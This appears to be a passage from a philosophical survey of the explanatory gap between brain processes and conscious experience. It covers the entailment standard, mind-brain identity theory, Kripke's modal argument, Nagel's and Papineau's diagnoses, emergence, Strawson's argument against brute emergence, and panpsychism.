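The third test of an outline is whether it says why the explanation would yield the target. Under the entailment standard, this means the outline must show how the facts about experience could be deduced from the physical facts. It can leave out which neurons are involved and how they are connected, since research could fill in those details. But it must give some idea of a causal role such that anything playing that role would be having an experience. Someone who knew nothing about hydrogen could still give such an outline for ice, by saying that ice must consist of parts that hold one another in place when cold.

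This is why more neuroscience alone could not supply an outline. P already contains everything that neuroscientists will ever discover about the brain, along with the rest of physical science. Chalmers and Jackson are in effect asking whether anyone could reason from P to the pain. If not, further facts about the timing or wiring of neurons will not help, because P already includes them.

The entailment standard therefore leaves little room for Block, who rejects functional analyses of experience but thinks science may one day close the gap. If there is a correct functional analysis, deflationists can already give an outline. If experience cannot be analysed in terms of structure and dynamics, there will never be a purely physical outline. Block can hope for a new concept that would make the connection clear, as the idea of kinetic energy did for heat. But to meet the standard, the concept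 would have to reveal a causal role in experience that nobody had noticed, or describe something physical that goes beyond structure and dynamics. If it does neither, he has to reject the standard.

### Are the facts about water deducible?

Block and Stalnaker reject the requirement that the facts about experience be deducible from the physical facts. They argue that the facts about water and life don't follow a priori from microphysics either, although nobody doubts that water and living things are physical. If they are right, experience isn't unusual in failing to meet the requirement.

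Part of their case is that nobody can define "water" in a way that would support the deduction. Suppose we define it as the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes and seas around here. There might have turned out to be two such liquids, and it is not obvious from the definition what we should say then. Chalmers and Jackson agree that a perfect definition is probably not available, but they deny that a deduction needs one. They use an example based on the work of the philosopher Edmund Gettier:

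Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where Brown is, but he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona.

Smith's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but he doesn't know it. Readers can see this just by thinking about the story, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without agreeing on a definition. Chalmers and Jackson argue that, in the same way, someone who has the concept of water can tell from a full enough description which stuff is water, without being able to define water. So experience could meet the standard without an exact definition of pain, as long as a full enough physical description let us see that someone was in pain.

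Block and Stalnaker also imagine a woman who has never heard of molecules. Someone gives her a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of some boiling water. She can't deduce that the water is boiling, because for all she knows her own surroundings contain some other liquid. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she is missing I, the "you are here" marker. They give a similar reply to the suggestion that there might be "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. P alone doesn't rule it out, but P and T together do. Block and Stalnaker object that T is not part of physics. Chalmers and Jackson agree, and never claimed that it was. These replies seem right to me, but they show only that the woman and ghost heat are not counterexamples to the thesis, which already includes T and I.

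Block and Stalnaker raise a harder objection. In a passage that Chalmers and Jackson quote, they say that our armchair judgements about such cases draw on our concepts and also on "implicit and explicit theories and general methodological principles" absorbed from our scientific culture. We may, for instance, be relying on a belief that the world is fairly simple. That belief rests on experience, so the deduction would not be a priori.

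Chalmers and Jackson reply that we can also say what would count as water in a complicated world. If that world turned out to be ours, the belief that the world is simple would be false, so it couldn't justify us in calling something water. If we use the belief only when thinking about simple worlds, we don't need to assume it in advance, because anyone with the full description of a simple world could see that it was simple.

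This reply assumes that our judgements about strange worlds are knowledge, but some of them may be closer to decisions. As scientists learned more about the various diseases behind one syndrome, people began to use the word "rheumatism" for the syndrome instead of the diseases. Chalmers and Jackson allow that it may have been just as reasonable to use the word for the most common of the diseases. They consider such cases exceptional, though Block and Stalnaker would probably find more of them.

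Even if Block and Stalnaker are right about water, experience may still be different. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, finds a gap even between hydrogen and oxygen atoms and the H2O molecule they form, before anyone asks whether H2O is water. Rabin (2019) replies that we can grant such a gap between quarks and koalas, and a parallel one between quarks and consciousness, but that consciousness leaves a further one. One reason to think so is that, given a general principle that suitably arranged parts make up a whole, we seem able to deduce that there is a koala, but not what it is like to be one.

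### What may an ideal reasoner know already?

Rowlands (2001), in *Consciousness and supervenience*, doubts that anyone could deduce higher-level facts from basic physical facts. He considers Laplace's Demon, an imaginary being that knows the position of every particle. To work out that there are giraffes, the demon would have to know what counts as a giraffe, and that isn't a fact about particles. It also couldn't start with an easier concept and build up from there, because if we define each higher-level property by its causes and effects, many of these will be higher-level properties that need defining too. Rowlands compares this to the problem with earlier attempts to define mental states by behaviour. Someone who wants a drink will go to the fridge only if they also believe there is a drink in it, so a definition of the desire has to mention a belief.

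Joseph Levine replied in a review of Rowlands's book, *The Nature of Consciousness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He agrees that the demon could not get its concepts from a list of facts about particles, but says nobody claimed it could. The question is what follows a priori, so the demon may use whatever it knows a priori, including what its concepts involve. Giving it the concept of a giraffe does not tell it whether giraffes exist.

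Levine seems right about this. Rowlands suggests that to have the concept of a giraffe, the demon would need to know that giraffes have a certain genetic profile. That would be a substantial fact about the world, but people had the concept long before they had heard of genes. The circle of definitions wouldn't stop the demon either, because it could consider all the roles together and look for a set of things that jointly fill them. Rowlands himself allows that the demon could work out the higher-level facts if it had analyses of this kind.

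Rowlands has another argument, which does not depend on the demon. Someone might believe that life is a non-physical gift from God, and that two worlds could be physically identical although only one contained life. Rowlands thinks this person would be badly mistaken but not conceptually confused. If so, the facts about life do not follow a priori from the physical facts, yet biologists can explain life.

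A defender of the entailment standard can answer that a priori truths need not be obvious. If someone were told in full how the creatures in the supposedly lifeless world grow, heal, feed and breed, and still insisted that none of them was alive, we might well begin to doubt that they meant what we mean by "alive". Most people do not react this way to someone who says that a zombie feels nothing.

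### Does it matter how we describe experience?

In *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’*, Carruthers (2004) accepts the entailment standard for the sake of argument and tries to show that experience could meet it. He thinks physical accounts can entail facts about ordinary things because most of our concepts of those things are broadly functional, as Levine said of heat.

But we can also think of an experience simply as *this* feeling, the one we recognise when we have it. Carruthers calls such a concept purely recognitional, though philosophers usually call it a phenomenal concept. Because it has no connection with any causal role, no physical description could entail that a creature has *this* feeling.

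Carruthers denies that explaining a fact requires deducing it under every description. If he is holding up five fingers, then in one sense it is the same fact that the number of fingers he is holding up is the smallest prime greater than three. Any fact can be described in infinitely many ways, and he thinks it unreasonable to demand a deduction for each. So we could describe experiences from the outside, as states that people can recognise by introspection, that are too finely detailed to put into words, and that people tend to regard as private. He thinks a good theory could entail that we have such states, and could also explain why we still feel that something has been left out.

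This changes the target, so it fails the first test of an outline. Carruthers replies that scientists often change their targets. Astronomers used to ask why the sun moves across the sky, and now explain why it appears to. Before Darwin, people thought each species had its own underlying essence, and biologists no longer try to explain why there are species in that sense.

In these examples, scientists dropped the old question because it assumed something false, such as that the sun goes round the earth. Carruthers does not deny that we have *this* feeling, so he has less reason to drop the question of why we have it. He himself acknowledges that astronomers can now deduce everything they still believe about the sun's movements, whereas his account would leave out all our beliefs that use purely recognitional concepts.

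The example of the fingers doesn't help much either. Anyone who knows that he is holding up five fingers can work out that the number is the smallest prime greater than three. There are infinitely many such descriptions, but that doesn't matter, since a few axioms of arithmetic entail infinitely many theorems. Experience is puzzling because one particular description, the one we started with, does not seem to follow from the others.

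Carruthers still has a reasonable point that an explanation is complete when it has answered every question that needs an answer. He thinks a good enough theory might persuade us that the remaining question no longer needs one, though whether we should be persuaded depends on the theory.

### Do scientists explain things by deducing them?

Taylor (2016), in *Explanation and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that nobody has given a good reason for privileging deductive explanation, the kind that discussions of the gap assume is missing. Whether there is a gap depends on the kind of explanation sought, so we may lack one kind of explanation of consciousness and have another.

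Many good explanations are not deductions. A doctor can explain why a patient has paresis, a form of paralysis, by pointing out that he had untreated syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, but most of them never develop it, so nobody could have deduced that this patient would. Carruthers notes that the deductive view of explanation, which Hempel held, is now a minority position.

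But the paresis example concerns an earlier cause and a later effect. P covers every moment, so it already includes the damage to the patient's nervous system and the way his limbs fail to move. These facts settle whether he is paralysed. Chalmers and Jackson can accept that there are many chance events nobody could have predicted, because they are concerned with how lower-level facts relate to higher-level ones, not with how causes relate to their effects.

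Carruthers also thinks that an explanation may depend on there being a deduction even if it isn't one itself. A chemist can explain a change in the pH of a solution, without deducing anything, by saying that the concentration of hydrogen ions has changed. But Carruthers thinks it plausible that we accept her explanation only because we can see that changing the concentration would produce exactly the effects we associate with a change in pH. When we can't see a connection of this kind, we may have found only a correlation.

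Taylor could reply that this shows at most that the familiar cases allow a deduction, not that the deduction makes them explanations. Someone who wants to relieve pain may need to know only which brain processes to interfere with. But the deduction is harder to do without when deciding whether Levine's aliens, which have hydraulic nervous systems, feel pain.

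## If an experience is a brain process, is there anything left to explain?

Both sides in the dispute over deduction talk about getting from facts about the brain to facts about experience. Identity theorists think there is no such step, because experiences are brain processes. A chemist who finds H2O in a glass doesn't look for what turns it into water, because H2O is water. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, then nothing turns the firing into pain either, and a story about how pain emerges from the firing would describe something that never happens.

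Something still causes the firing. Lipton points out that conscious states have physical causes whether or not they are physical themselves, and he thinks scientists should look for those causes and leave the identity question to philosophers. But learning what causes the firing would not satisfy Levine or Chalmers, who want to know why the firing hurts.

U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart put forward the identity theory in the 1950s. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), its early supporters compared pain and C-fibre firing to lightning and electrical discharge. They wanted to show that such an identity makes sense and that science would gain from accepting it. They also thought that these identities, though true, could have been false, a belief most identity theorists have since given up because of Kripke.

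### Why is Cicero Tully?

In 1966 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim set out a line of reasoning that identity theorists still use. Suppose people are in pain whenever, and only when, their brains are in a certain state. That correlation needs explaining, and one explanation is that pain is that brain state. If someone then asks why pain is that state, Kim's reply is that the question makes no sense, any more than it makes sense to ask why Cicero is Tully. ("Tully" is an old English name for Cicero.)

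Papineau (2010) argues in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* that there is nothing to explain about an identity because it could not have been otherwise. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens might ask why he had two names, or why nobody had mentioned it before, but not why he was Samuel Clemens.

The full argument against the demand for a story of emergence is short:

1. Evidence can support an identity, but nothing explains why it holds.
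2. The relation between an experience and its brain process is an identity.
3. So it is a mistake to ask for an explanation of that relation.

The first premise is slightly too strong. In *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda*, Morris (2011) notes that mathematicians explain truths that could not have been otherwise. He also thinks identity theorists can't consistently say that identities explain other facts but never have explanations themselves. If "pain is C-fibre firing" helps explain why someone is in pain, then "Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne" and "Samuel Langhorne is Sam Clemens" should together help explain why Mark Twain is Sam Clemens. Morris admits that this explanation isn't deep, since any two of the three identities yield the third. Identity theorists can accept his point and still say that "pain is C-fibre firing" needs no more explanation than "Mark Twain is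 Sam Clemens".

Chalmers and Jackson think chemists can give a more substantial explanation of why water is H2O, by deducing that it is. If we can't similarly deduce that pain is a brain process, the identity theorist, unlike the chemist, leaves something unexplained.

Papineau asks what scientists would gain by deducing that an experience is a brain process instead of inferring it from observation. Suppose neuroscientists come to believe that pain is C-fibre firing just because the two always occur together. They also know that injuries make C-fibres fire and that the firing makes people pull away, so they can explain why injuries hurt and why people in pain pull away. Deducing the identity would not improve these explanations. Papineau goes through the other facts that a deduction might explain and finds none that an identity inferred from observation leaves unexplained.

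### Evidence for an identity

Saying that two things are identical does not make them so. Someone who thought lightning was the sound of thunder could not defend that idea by pointing out that identities need no explanation. A dualist can agree with everything Kim says about Cicero and still deny that pain and C-fibre firing are the same thing.

Block and Stalnaker think we should accept identities when they belong to the best explanation of what we observe. In their example, as Morris sets it out, physicists can explain why H2O molecules form a lattice when their average kinetic energy falls. This also explains why water freezes when it gets colder, but only if water is H2O, temperature is average kinetic energy and freezing is the formation of the lattice. The identities give us an explanation we would otherwise lack, which is a reason to believe them.

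Kim later objected that these identities explain nothing and only redescribe what physicists have already explained. Block answers, in a passage Morris quotes, that explanation, like knowledge, depends on how we describe things. Someone can know that a pond has frozen without knowing that a lattice has formed, and can likewise have an explanation of one but not the other.

It is less clear what the identity of pain with C-fibre firing would explain. It might explain why the two are correlated, but *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* raises a dilemma. If the correlation is trivial, as it is trivial that Cicero is always where Tully is, there was nothing to explain. If it is a substantial fact, the identity meant to explain it seems just as brute as the dualist's psychophysical law. The paper suggests starting from the effects of pain instead. Pain makes a person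 pull a hand away, and so do processes in the nervous system. If the pain is one of those processes, it doesn't need a separate causal role. This is a better argument, but it works only if physical causes alone are enough to move the hand.

McGinn, in *On Mind-Brain Relations*, complains that we discover ordinary identities but only postulate that experiences are brain processes. We could find out that Superman is Clark Kent by watching Clark Kent change his clothes and fly off, but we have no comparable way to discover that pain is a brain process. The identity theory can still be reasonable, since scientists often accept things they can't watch happening, but the case for it rests entirely on its explanatory advantages.

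Identity theorists also have to decide which identity to believe. If Levine's aliens feel pain when their valves open, pain is not simply C-fibre firing. Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, argues that whenever two experiences feel alike, a physicalist has to find a physical similarity that makes them alike. Saying that pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of valves doesn't provide one. Papineau is willing to identify pain with something more general, such as being in some state that injury causes and that makes a creature avoid injury. That would cover the aliens, but we cannot find out whether it is correct by studying human beings, because in us the general state and C-fibre firing always occur together. Identity theorists may therefore have good reason to believe that pain is some physical state without being able to say which.

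### Kripke on heat and pain

If Kripke's argument works, pain and C-fibre firing are two different things, and no evidence could save the identity theory. The argument relies on the idea of a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since someone else might have invented them. Kripke holds that "heat", "pain" and their scientific counterparts are all rigid designators. If two rigid designators pick out one thing, there is no possible situation in which they pick out different things. So if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else, and the same is true of pain if it is C-fibre firing.

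Kripke then contrasts heat with pain, a contrast Levine later adopted. Heat without moving molecules and pain without C-fibre firing both seem possible. We can explain away the first appearance but not the second, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concludes that pain really could occur without C-fibre firing, and therefore that pain is not C-fibre firing.

Identifying pain with a functional state instead doesn't help. Levine describes Block's example, in which the whole population of China is organised to satisfy a complete functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation would not be in pain, so this identity also looks as if it could be false.

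Nagel, in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, suggests another explanation of why a pain seems separable from a brain process. We imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles it. We imagine that a brain process is absent by putting ourselves into a state like the one we would be in if we saw that it wasn't there. Because these are different uses of the imagination, we can always combine them and imagine the pain without the process, even if the two are necessarily the same thing.

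Papineau, in *Theories of Consciousness*, thinks the explanation can be simpler still. Anyone who knows the names "Judy Garland" and "Frances Gumm" can think that Judy Garland is not Frances Gumm just by joining the names with "is not". This is impossible, since both names belong to the same person, but people can easily think it without imagining some other situation that is possible. People also have two concepts of pain, one from feeling it and one from science, so they can think in the same way that pain is not a brain process, even if it is one.

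An opponent may ask how the concept that comes from feeling pain picks pain out. If it does so through a property of the pain, such as its hurtfulness, physicalists must say that hurtfulness is physical too, and the same question will arise about hurtfulness. *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection* describes this as the possible start of a regress. Papineau answers that the concept refers to pain directly. He points out that some concepts must work like this, because if every concept picked out its object through a further property, we would need another concept for that property, and so on forever.

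Kripke showed that the explanation that works for heat does not work for pain. To show that pain is not a brain process, he would need to rule out every other explanation, and the ones Nagel and Papineau offer are at least plausible. Neither explains how a feeling could be the firing of nerve fibres, though, and Nagel thought nobody had any idea.

### Matter is energy

Nagel thinks that when we hear that experiences are brain processes, we are in the same position as a Greek philosopher before Socrates who is told that matter is energy. The claim is true, and the philosopher knows what "is" means, but he has no idea how the claim could be true.

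According to Nagel, we can understand an identity claim only if we have at least a rough idea of how each term refers and how both could refer to the same thing. A background theory usually gives us this. People picked out lightning by its flash, and physicists now describe it as an electrical discharge. A Martian scientist with no eyes could understand the physicists' description, because the flash is only how lightning looks to us, and we can leave it out and still be talking about lightning. But if we leave out what an experience is like for the person having it, we seem to leave out the experience itself. So it is hard to see how a description the Martian could understand would describe the experience.

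Nagel does not conclude that physicalism is false, and he thinks we may even have evidence that it is true. He compares our position to that of a person who has never heard of metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If nobody else could have opened the safe, the person has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, despite having no idea how that could be.

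This person doesn't need to explain why an animal is itself, and is already justified in believing there was only one animal, but lacks an explanation of how a caterpillar could be a butterfly. Likewise, an identity theorist can have evidence that pain is a brain process, and rightly refuse to say why it is, but still not understand how it could be.

A biologist can help the owner of the safe by describing what happened between the two stages. Nobody can do this for pain and C-fibre firing, because if they are the same thing, there are no stages between them. An explanation would instead have to show how two such different ways of thinking could be about one thing.

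Block agrees with identity theorists that nobody can explain an identity, but he still asks, "How could one property be both subjective and objective?" His partial answer is that only our concepts of a property are subjective or objective. He can think of a cramp in his leg as a sudden muscle contraction, which is an objective concept, or he can attend to how it feels and think of it as this thing in his leg, which is a subjective one. Both are concepts of the same cramp. In the same way, he could have two concepts of the feeling of the cramp, one subjective and the other taken from neuroscience.

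This removes the appearance of contradiction, but Block thinks the puzzle remains. Before Einstein, physicists could have accepted that two concepts can apply to one thing and still had no way to understand how mass and energy could be the same. Similarly, we don't know which objective concept picks out the same property as our concept of a given experience, or how both concepts could refer to that property.

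Levine draws a more worrying conclusion. He agrees that things simply are what they are, but observes that when we wonder about an identity, we are usually wondering how one thing could have such different properties. If a man you meet today is the little boy you knew twenty years ago, you may wonder how one person could have been both so small and so large. If the puzzle about pain is of this kind, it must involve two properties, and a physicalist has to say that both are physical. Morris thinks this challenges physicalism but doesn't refute it. He replies, in part, that it makes some sense to ask for an explanation of any informative identity, so our being able to ask about pain doesn't show that there are two properties.

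Levine also tries to explain why identities involving experience seem to have a gap in them. He thinks most of our concepts refer to things without telling us anything substantial about them, whereas the concept we get from having an experience tells us something substantial about that experience. Block replies that someone might think of orange by seeing it and of yellowish red only in words, yet the claim that orange is a yellowish red would not seem to have a gap. The example shows that Levine's explanation isn't enough. But anyone who has mixed paints has a rough idea of how a yellowish red could be orange, and nobody has even a rough idea of how C-fibre activity could be pain.

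In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell describes how the two ways of thinking might be connected. She imagines a computer with some files that describe all of its relevant internal states and others that contain the states themselves, as a quotation contains the words it is about. If its designers wire it correctly, it can match the state in one file with the description in another. Yetter-Chappell argues that if physicalism is true, a conscious being could be built the same way, and it could tell immediately that a particular feeling is a particular brain state. On her account, we can't do this because we are wired differently. Her account helps if we already accept that the feeling is one of the being's physical states. A dualist will say that the being has only matched a physical state with its description, and that the feeling is something else that accompanies that state.

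### Hard to explain or just hard to believe?

Papineau thinks philosophers have misdiagnosed the problem. In his view, a mind-brain identity leaves nothing unexplained. He thinks all of us, including physicalists, are dualists at heart, and that the identity seems to leave something unexplained only because we can't bring ourselves to believe it.

Papineau infers from how physicalists talk, and from what seems possible to them, that they don't fully believe their own theory. Many who reject dualism still say that the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it. Those phrases suit two separate things, such as fire and smoke. H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. Physicalists also tend to feel, at least at first, that zombies are possible, although their theory implies that they aren't. Nobody who knows that Cicero is Tully feels that Cicero could have existed without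 Tully. If pain and brain activity were two things, there would be a real question about why one produces the other, and Papineau thinks this is the question that bothers people.

Papineau has a theory about why we find the identity so hard to believe. When we think about what an experience of red is like, we are usually imagining or looking at something red. When we think about neurons, we do neither, so the scientific way of thinking seems to leave the experience out. Thinking about neurons doesn't give us the experience of red, but we can still be thinking about that experience, just as we can think about measles without having it. Papineau calls the mistake of concluding otherwise the antipathetic fallacy.

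Pär Sundström has objected that if this were the source of the trouble, we would also find it hard to believe that the experience of seeing red is John's most noticeable experience at the moment. The words "John's most noticeable experience" don't bring red to mind either, but we accept the idea easily. Papineau answers that perhaps we do imagine red when we think about John, and says that someone should investigate. He does not claim to have settled where the intuition comes from, and he expects it to survive even if physicalism becomes orthodox, just as we still feel that the ground is at rest although we know that the earth is moving.

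Papineau is probably right about much talk of brains generating experience. But disbelief can't be the whole problem, because the owner of the safe might be certain that the butterfly was once the caterpillar and still be baffled. We also find it easy to believe that Cicero is Tully partly because we know how one man can have two names. If we had a similar idea of how a feeling could be a brain process, we might find that identity easier to believe.

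Valerie Hardcastle is more impatient with the puzzle. In *The Why of Consciousness*, a reply to Chalmers, she imagines a "water-mysterian", who accepts everything chemists say about water but still wants to know why it is H2O, and a "life-mysterian", who accepts the biology but still wants the aliveness of living things explained. She thinks there is nothing useful to say to either of them, or to people who find consciousness mysterious in the same way. In her view, explanations answer the questions of a particular audience. Materialists are explaining consciousness to one another, so people who reject their standards of explanation should not expect to be satisfied.

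We can answer someone who finds it mysterious that water is H2O by showing her how a collection of H2O molecules would do everything that water does. It is hard to think what else she could want to know. But someone who asks the same kind of question about pain can still want to know why it hurts. If explanations are only for people who already accept the project, a dualist could say the same about psychophysical laws, and neither side would have any reason to listen to the other.

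Like Levine, Hardcastle expects brute facts only in basic physics, so she does not treat the identity as one. She also grants that water may seem unmysterious because we can place it in a large body of chemistry and physics, and that we may not yet have anything comparable for consciousness. If so, she says, much as Nagel does, no identification will seem satisfying until we know more about the mind and brain.

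If pain is a brain process, identity theorists don't have to explain why it is. They do have to give reasons for believing that it is, and they have some, although these leave open which process it is. They should also explain how pain could be a brain process, but they can reasonably hold their view without doing so, just as the owner of the safe can reasonably believe that the caterpillar became the butterfly without knowing how. But if they claim to have explained experience, it isn't enough to reject the third test of an outline on the grounds that the process is the experience rather than something that yields it. They need to give at least a rough idea of how the process that a neuroscientist measures could be the pain that the cook feels.

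## What would a story of how consciousness emerges have to contain?

Identity theorists don't need a story of how experience emerges from the brain, because they think experience is a process in the brain. Many other people want such a story, but they don't all want the same thing. Someone who asks how the burned cook's pain emerges may want to know how the present state of the cook's brain could amount to pain. They may want the law of nature that connects brain states of that kind with pain. Or they may be asking how a planet that once had only rock and water came to have creatures that can feel pain.

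Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), distinguishes constitutive accounts, which explain why certain complex physical systems have minds whatever their origin, from historical accounts, which explain how such systems arose. He counts theories that link brains to experiences by special laws as constitutive, but it helps to treat these theories as a separate kind, because a law can connect two things without either being made of the other.

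### Constitution and history

A constitutive account of experience would explain why a certain brain state hurts, but not how brains came to exist. Nagel draws an analogy with jet aircraft, which the laws of nature make possible but whose existence we can't explain without mentioning engineers. A constitutive account would similarly leave open whether brains came from natural selection, from some tendency of matter to organise itself, or from God.

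A history would not supply the constitutive account either. A film of all the cook's ancestors back to the first bacteria, with every mutation labelled, would show nervous systems becoming more complicated, but not why it feels like anything to have one.

Nagel thinks that a complete constitutive theory and a complete evolutionary history might not together explain how consciousness emerged. Biologists might explain why certain organisms evolved, and a constitutive theory might imply that those organisms are conscious, while the evolution of consciousness still looked like an accident. Suppose four members of a family die in the same year from unrelated causes. We can explain each death, and so why those four people died, but it is still a coincidence that four members of one family died. It would not be a coincidence if they all had the same hereditary disease. Or suppose someone types 3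 + 5 = into a pocket calculator. The circuits explain why a certain shape lights up, but to explain why the calculator gave the right answer we have to add that somebody designed it to do arithmetic.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, once suggested to Nagel that consciousness might be like the redness of blood, a side effect of something useful. Nagel replied that identifying the cause of consciousness would not by itself explain it. But we can explain the redness of blood. Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and chemists can say why haemoglobin reflects red light. If someone could show as clearly why a brain like ours must have experiences, few people would complain that biologists had explained only the brain. Nagel comes close to conceding this when he says that evolutionary theory would go a long way towards explaining consciousness if experience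 were inseparable from the kind of physical organisation that natural selection produces. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the constitutive account.

Nagel suspects that the history will need teleological principles, which would make matter tend towards greater complexity in a way that the laws governing particles do not explain. Kristina Musholt, in *Nagel's "Mind and Cosmos"*, objects that such principles don't seem to address his main argument, that experience cannot be reduced to the functions of the brain. Even if matter did tend to form conscious creatures, we would still want to know what made them conscious.

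### Liquids, clocks and the smell of ammonia

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes two uses of the word "emergence". A weakly emergent property is surprising given the principles that govern a system's parts, but someone could in principle deduce it from facts about those parts. Liquidity is the usual example. No single H2O molecule is liquid, but many of them together can be, and a chemist can deduce this from their bonds.

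Chalmers also mentions the Game of Life, in which a computer switches the squares of a grid on and off in steps. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. Few people who read these rules would guess that a certain pattern of five squares will move diagonally across an empty grid forever, but anyone can work it out with pencil and paper.

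A strongly emergent property is one that nobody could deduce from the parts, even in principle. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, contrasts clocks with silver chloride. Someone who had never seen a clock could work out what it would do from the arrangement of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. But as far as Broad knew, a chemist could not work out what silver chloride was like from any amount of research on silver and chlorine, separately or in other compounds, and had to study a sample. Broad left open whether this would always be so, and within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds.

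Broad also asked what would be left unexplained if chemistry did turn out to be like clockwork. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see atoms. The archangel could work out that an electric discharge makes nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves easily in water. It could even predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But according to Broad, it could not know that ammonia would have its peculiar smell, or any smell at all, unless it had smelled some or someone had told it.

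Broad's archangel anticipates Jackson's Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, but Broad's claim goes further. Mary knows that people have some experience when they look at tomatoes, whereas the archangel could not work out that people smell anything at all when they sniff ammonia. The progress of chemistry since 1925 doesn't affect this claim, because Broad supposed that the archangel already knew all of chemistry. A deflationist can still say, as Dennett does of Mary, that the archangel would have nothing more to learn. Broad took it as obvious that qualities such as colours and smells differ in kind from the shapes and motions of particles. Chalmers, who has argued for a similar view at length, thinks that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

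### When does "it emerges" explain anything?

A physicist who says that liquidity emerges from molecules can explain how it arises from their bonds and motion. Someone who says that consciousness emerges from the complexity of the brain usually has no such explanation. They have told us only that brains are complex and that creatures with brains have experiences, which we already knew. This would not help us decide whether Levine's hydraulic aliens feel pain.

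But people who believe in strong emergence can offer more than a label. Broad thought that emergent properties obey laws, which he called trans-ordinal because they connect one level of organisation with the next. Under such a law, anything with certain parts in a certain arrangement has a certain property, and nothing deeper explains why. The dualist's psychophysical laws are of this kind. Broad pointed out that chemists had made great progress with laws they could not derive from anything more basic. For example, they had learned by comparing compounds that a particular grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic. A chemist who knew this could explain why a new compound was an acid without being able to explain the law.

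If neuroscientists found a general law connecting brain activity with experience, they could similarly use it to explain why the cook's hand throbs instead of itching, and perhaps to find out about the aliens. Nagel insists that the law would have to be systematic, because the fact that each experience depends on some brain state itself needs explaining. He can imagine a theory that made the connections begin to seem intelligible, but he thinks it would still seem like magic that purely physical parts could combine to produce a state that did not consist of their properties and relations.

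### Strawson's argument against brute emergence

The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *Realistic Monism* (2006), argues that this kind of emergence is incoherent. He is addressing physicalists who agree with him that experience is real and that everything real is physical, but who also assume that matter is wholly non-experiential in its basic nature. They have to say that experience emerges when matter comes together in the right way. Strawson thinks it could not:

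1. If experience emerges from matter, it depends wholly on matter. If some part of it came from elsewhere, that part would not have emerged.
2. So something about matter must make experience arise from it. We may never understand what this is, but God would.
3. Nothing about wholly non-experiential matter could make experience arise from it.
4. So experience does not emerge from wholly non-experiential matter.

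We can understand how liquidity emerges from molecules because we can describe both molecules and liquids in terms of shape, mass, charge and motion. As a closer comparison to consciousness, Strawson imagines someone who says that things with size consist of points with no size. He finds this absurd, though he knows that some people consider it respectable physics, and he finds it equally absurd that experience could come from something wholly non-experiential. He admits that his only further argument for anyone who doubts this is an appeal to simplicity.

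People once thought it just as obvious that life could not come from lifeless matter. Strawson replies that life, apart from experience, turned out to consist of processes that physics and chemistry can explain. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, scientists could explain how the copy breathed, grew and digested food, but not why it felt anything.

Another possible answer to Strawson is that there are fundamental laws that lead from certain complex arrangements of non-conscious things to consciousness. Jackson suggests this, according to *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*, Stubenberg's review of a book in which seventeen commentaries respond to Strawson. Every explanation stops somewhere, and Strawson himself accepts that the basic properties of particles may have no further explanation, so perhaps explanation can also stop at a law about brains.

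Strawson gives two arguments against brute emergence, and neither is convincing. The first is that if emergence could be brute, we could not rule out anything, even something emerging from nothing. But a basic law connecting brain states with pain would rule out a great deal, just as a basic law of gravity does. The second is that brute emergence would be a miracle that happened according to law, which is a contradiction because a miracle breaks a law. But if a basic law connects brain states with pain, a pain that obeys it is not a miracle.

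But brute laws help a physicalist less than they help a dualist. Stubenberg wonders whether Jackson's proposal amounts to anything more than accepting brute emergence. Physicalism requires the physical facts alone to necessitate the pain, and they don't if a further law is needed. Brute laws would therefore make strong emergence possible, but they wouldn't save the kind of physicalism Strawson criticises.

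Stoljar offers those physicalists further support. Strawson holds that we learn from physics only about the structure of matter, not its intrinsic nature. According to Stubenberg, Stoljar thinks Strawson therefore cannot consistently claim to know that non-experiential matter could not give rise to experience. Strawson might answer that he needs to know only that the matter is non-experiential, just as we can know that no collection of numbers weighs anything without knowing much about numbers. But then his argument depends on the conviction that experience cannot come from something that has none, which his opponents doubt.

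### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Strawson still has to explain how the cook can be in pain. The cook's brain is made of ordinary matter, and Strawson has argued that experience could not come from wholly non-experiential matter. He concludes that at least some of the basic constituents of matter involve experience. He thinks it would be very odd if only some did, so he supposes that they all do. This view, panpsychism, doesn't require stones or tables to have experiences of their own, and Strawson doesn't believe that they do.

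Strawson argues that physics gives us no reason to reject panpsychism, because it does not describe what matter is like in itself. He quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1928 that it was "rather silly" to suppose that matter has a hidden nature that excludes thought and then to wonder how thought arises. Strawson calls his view a form of physicalism, but many of his critics do not. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, classes panpsychism as non-physicalist.

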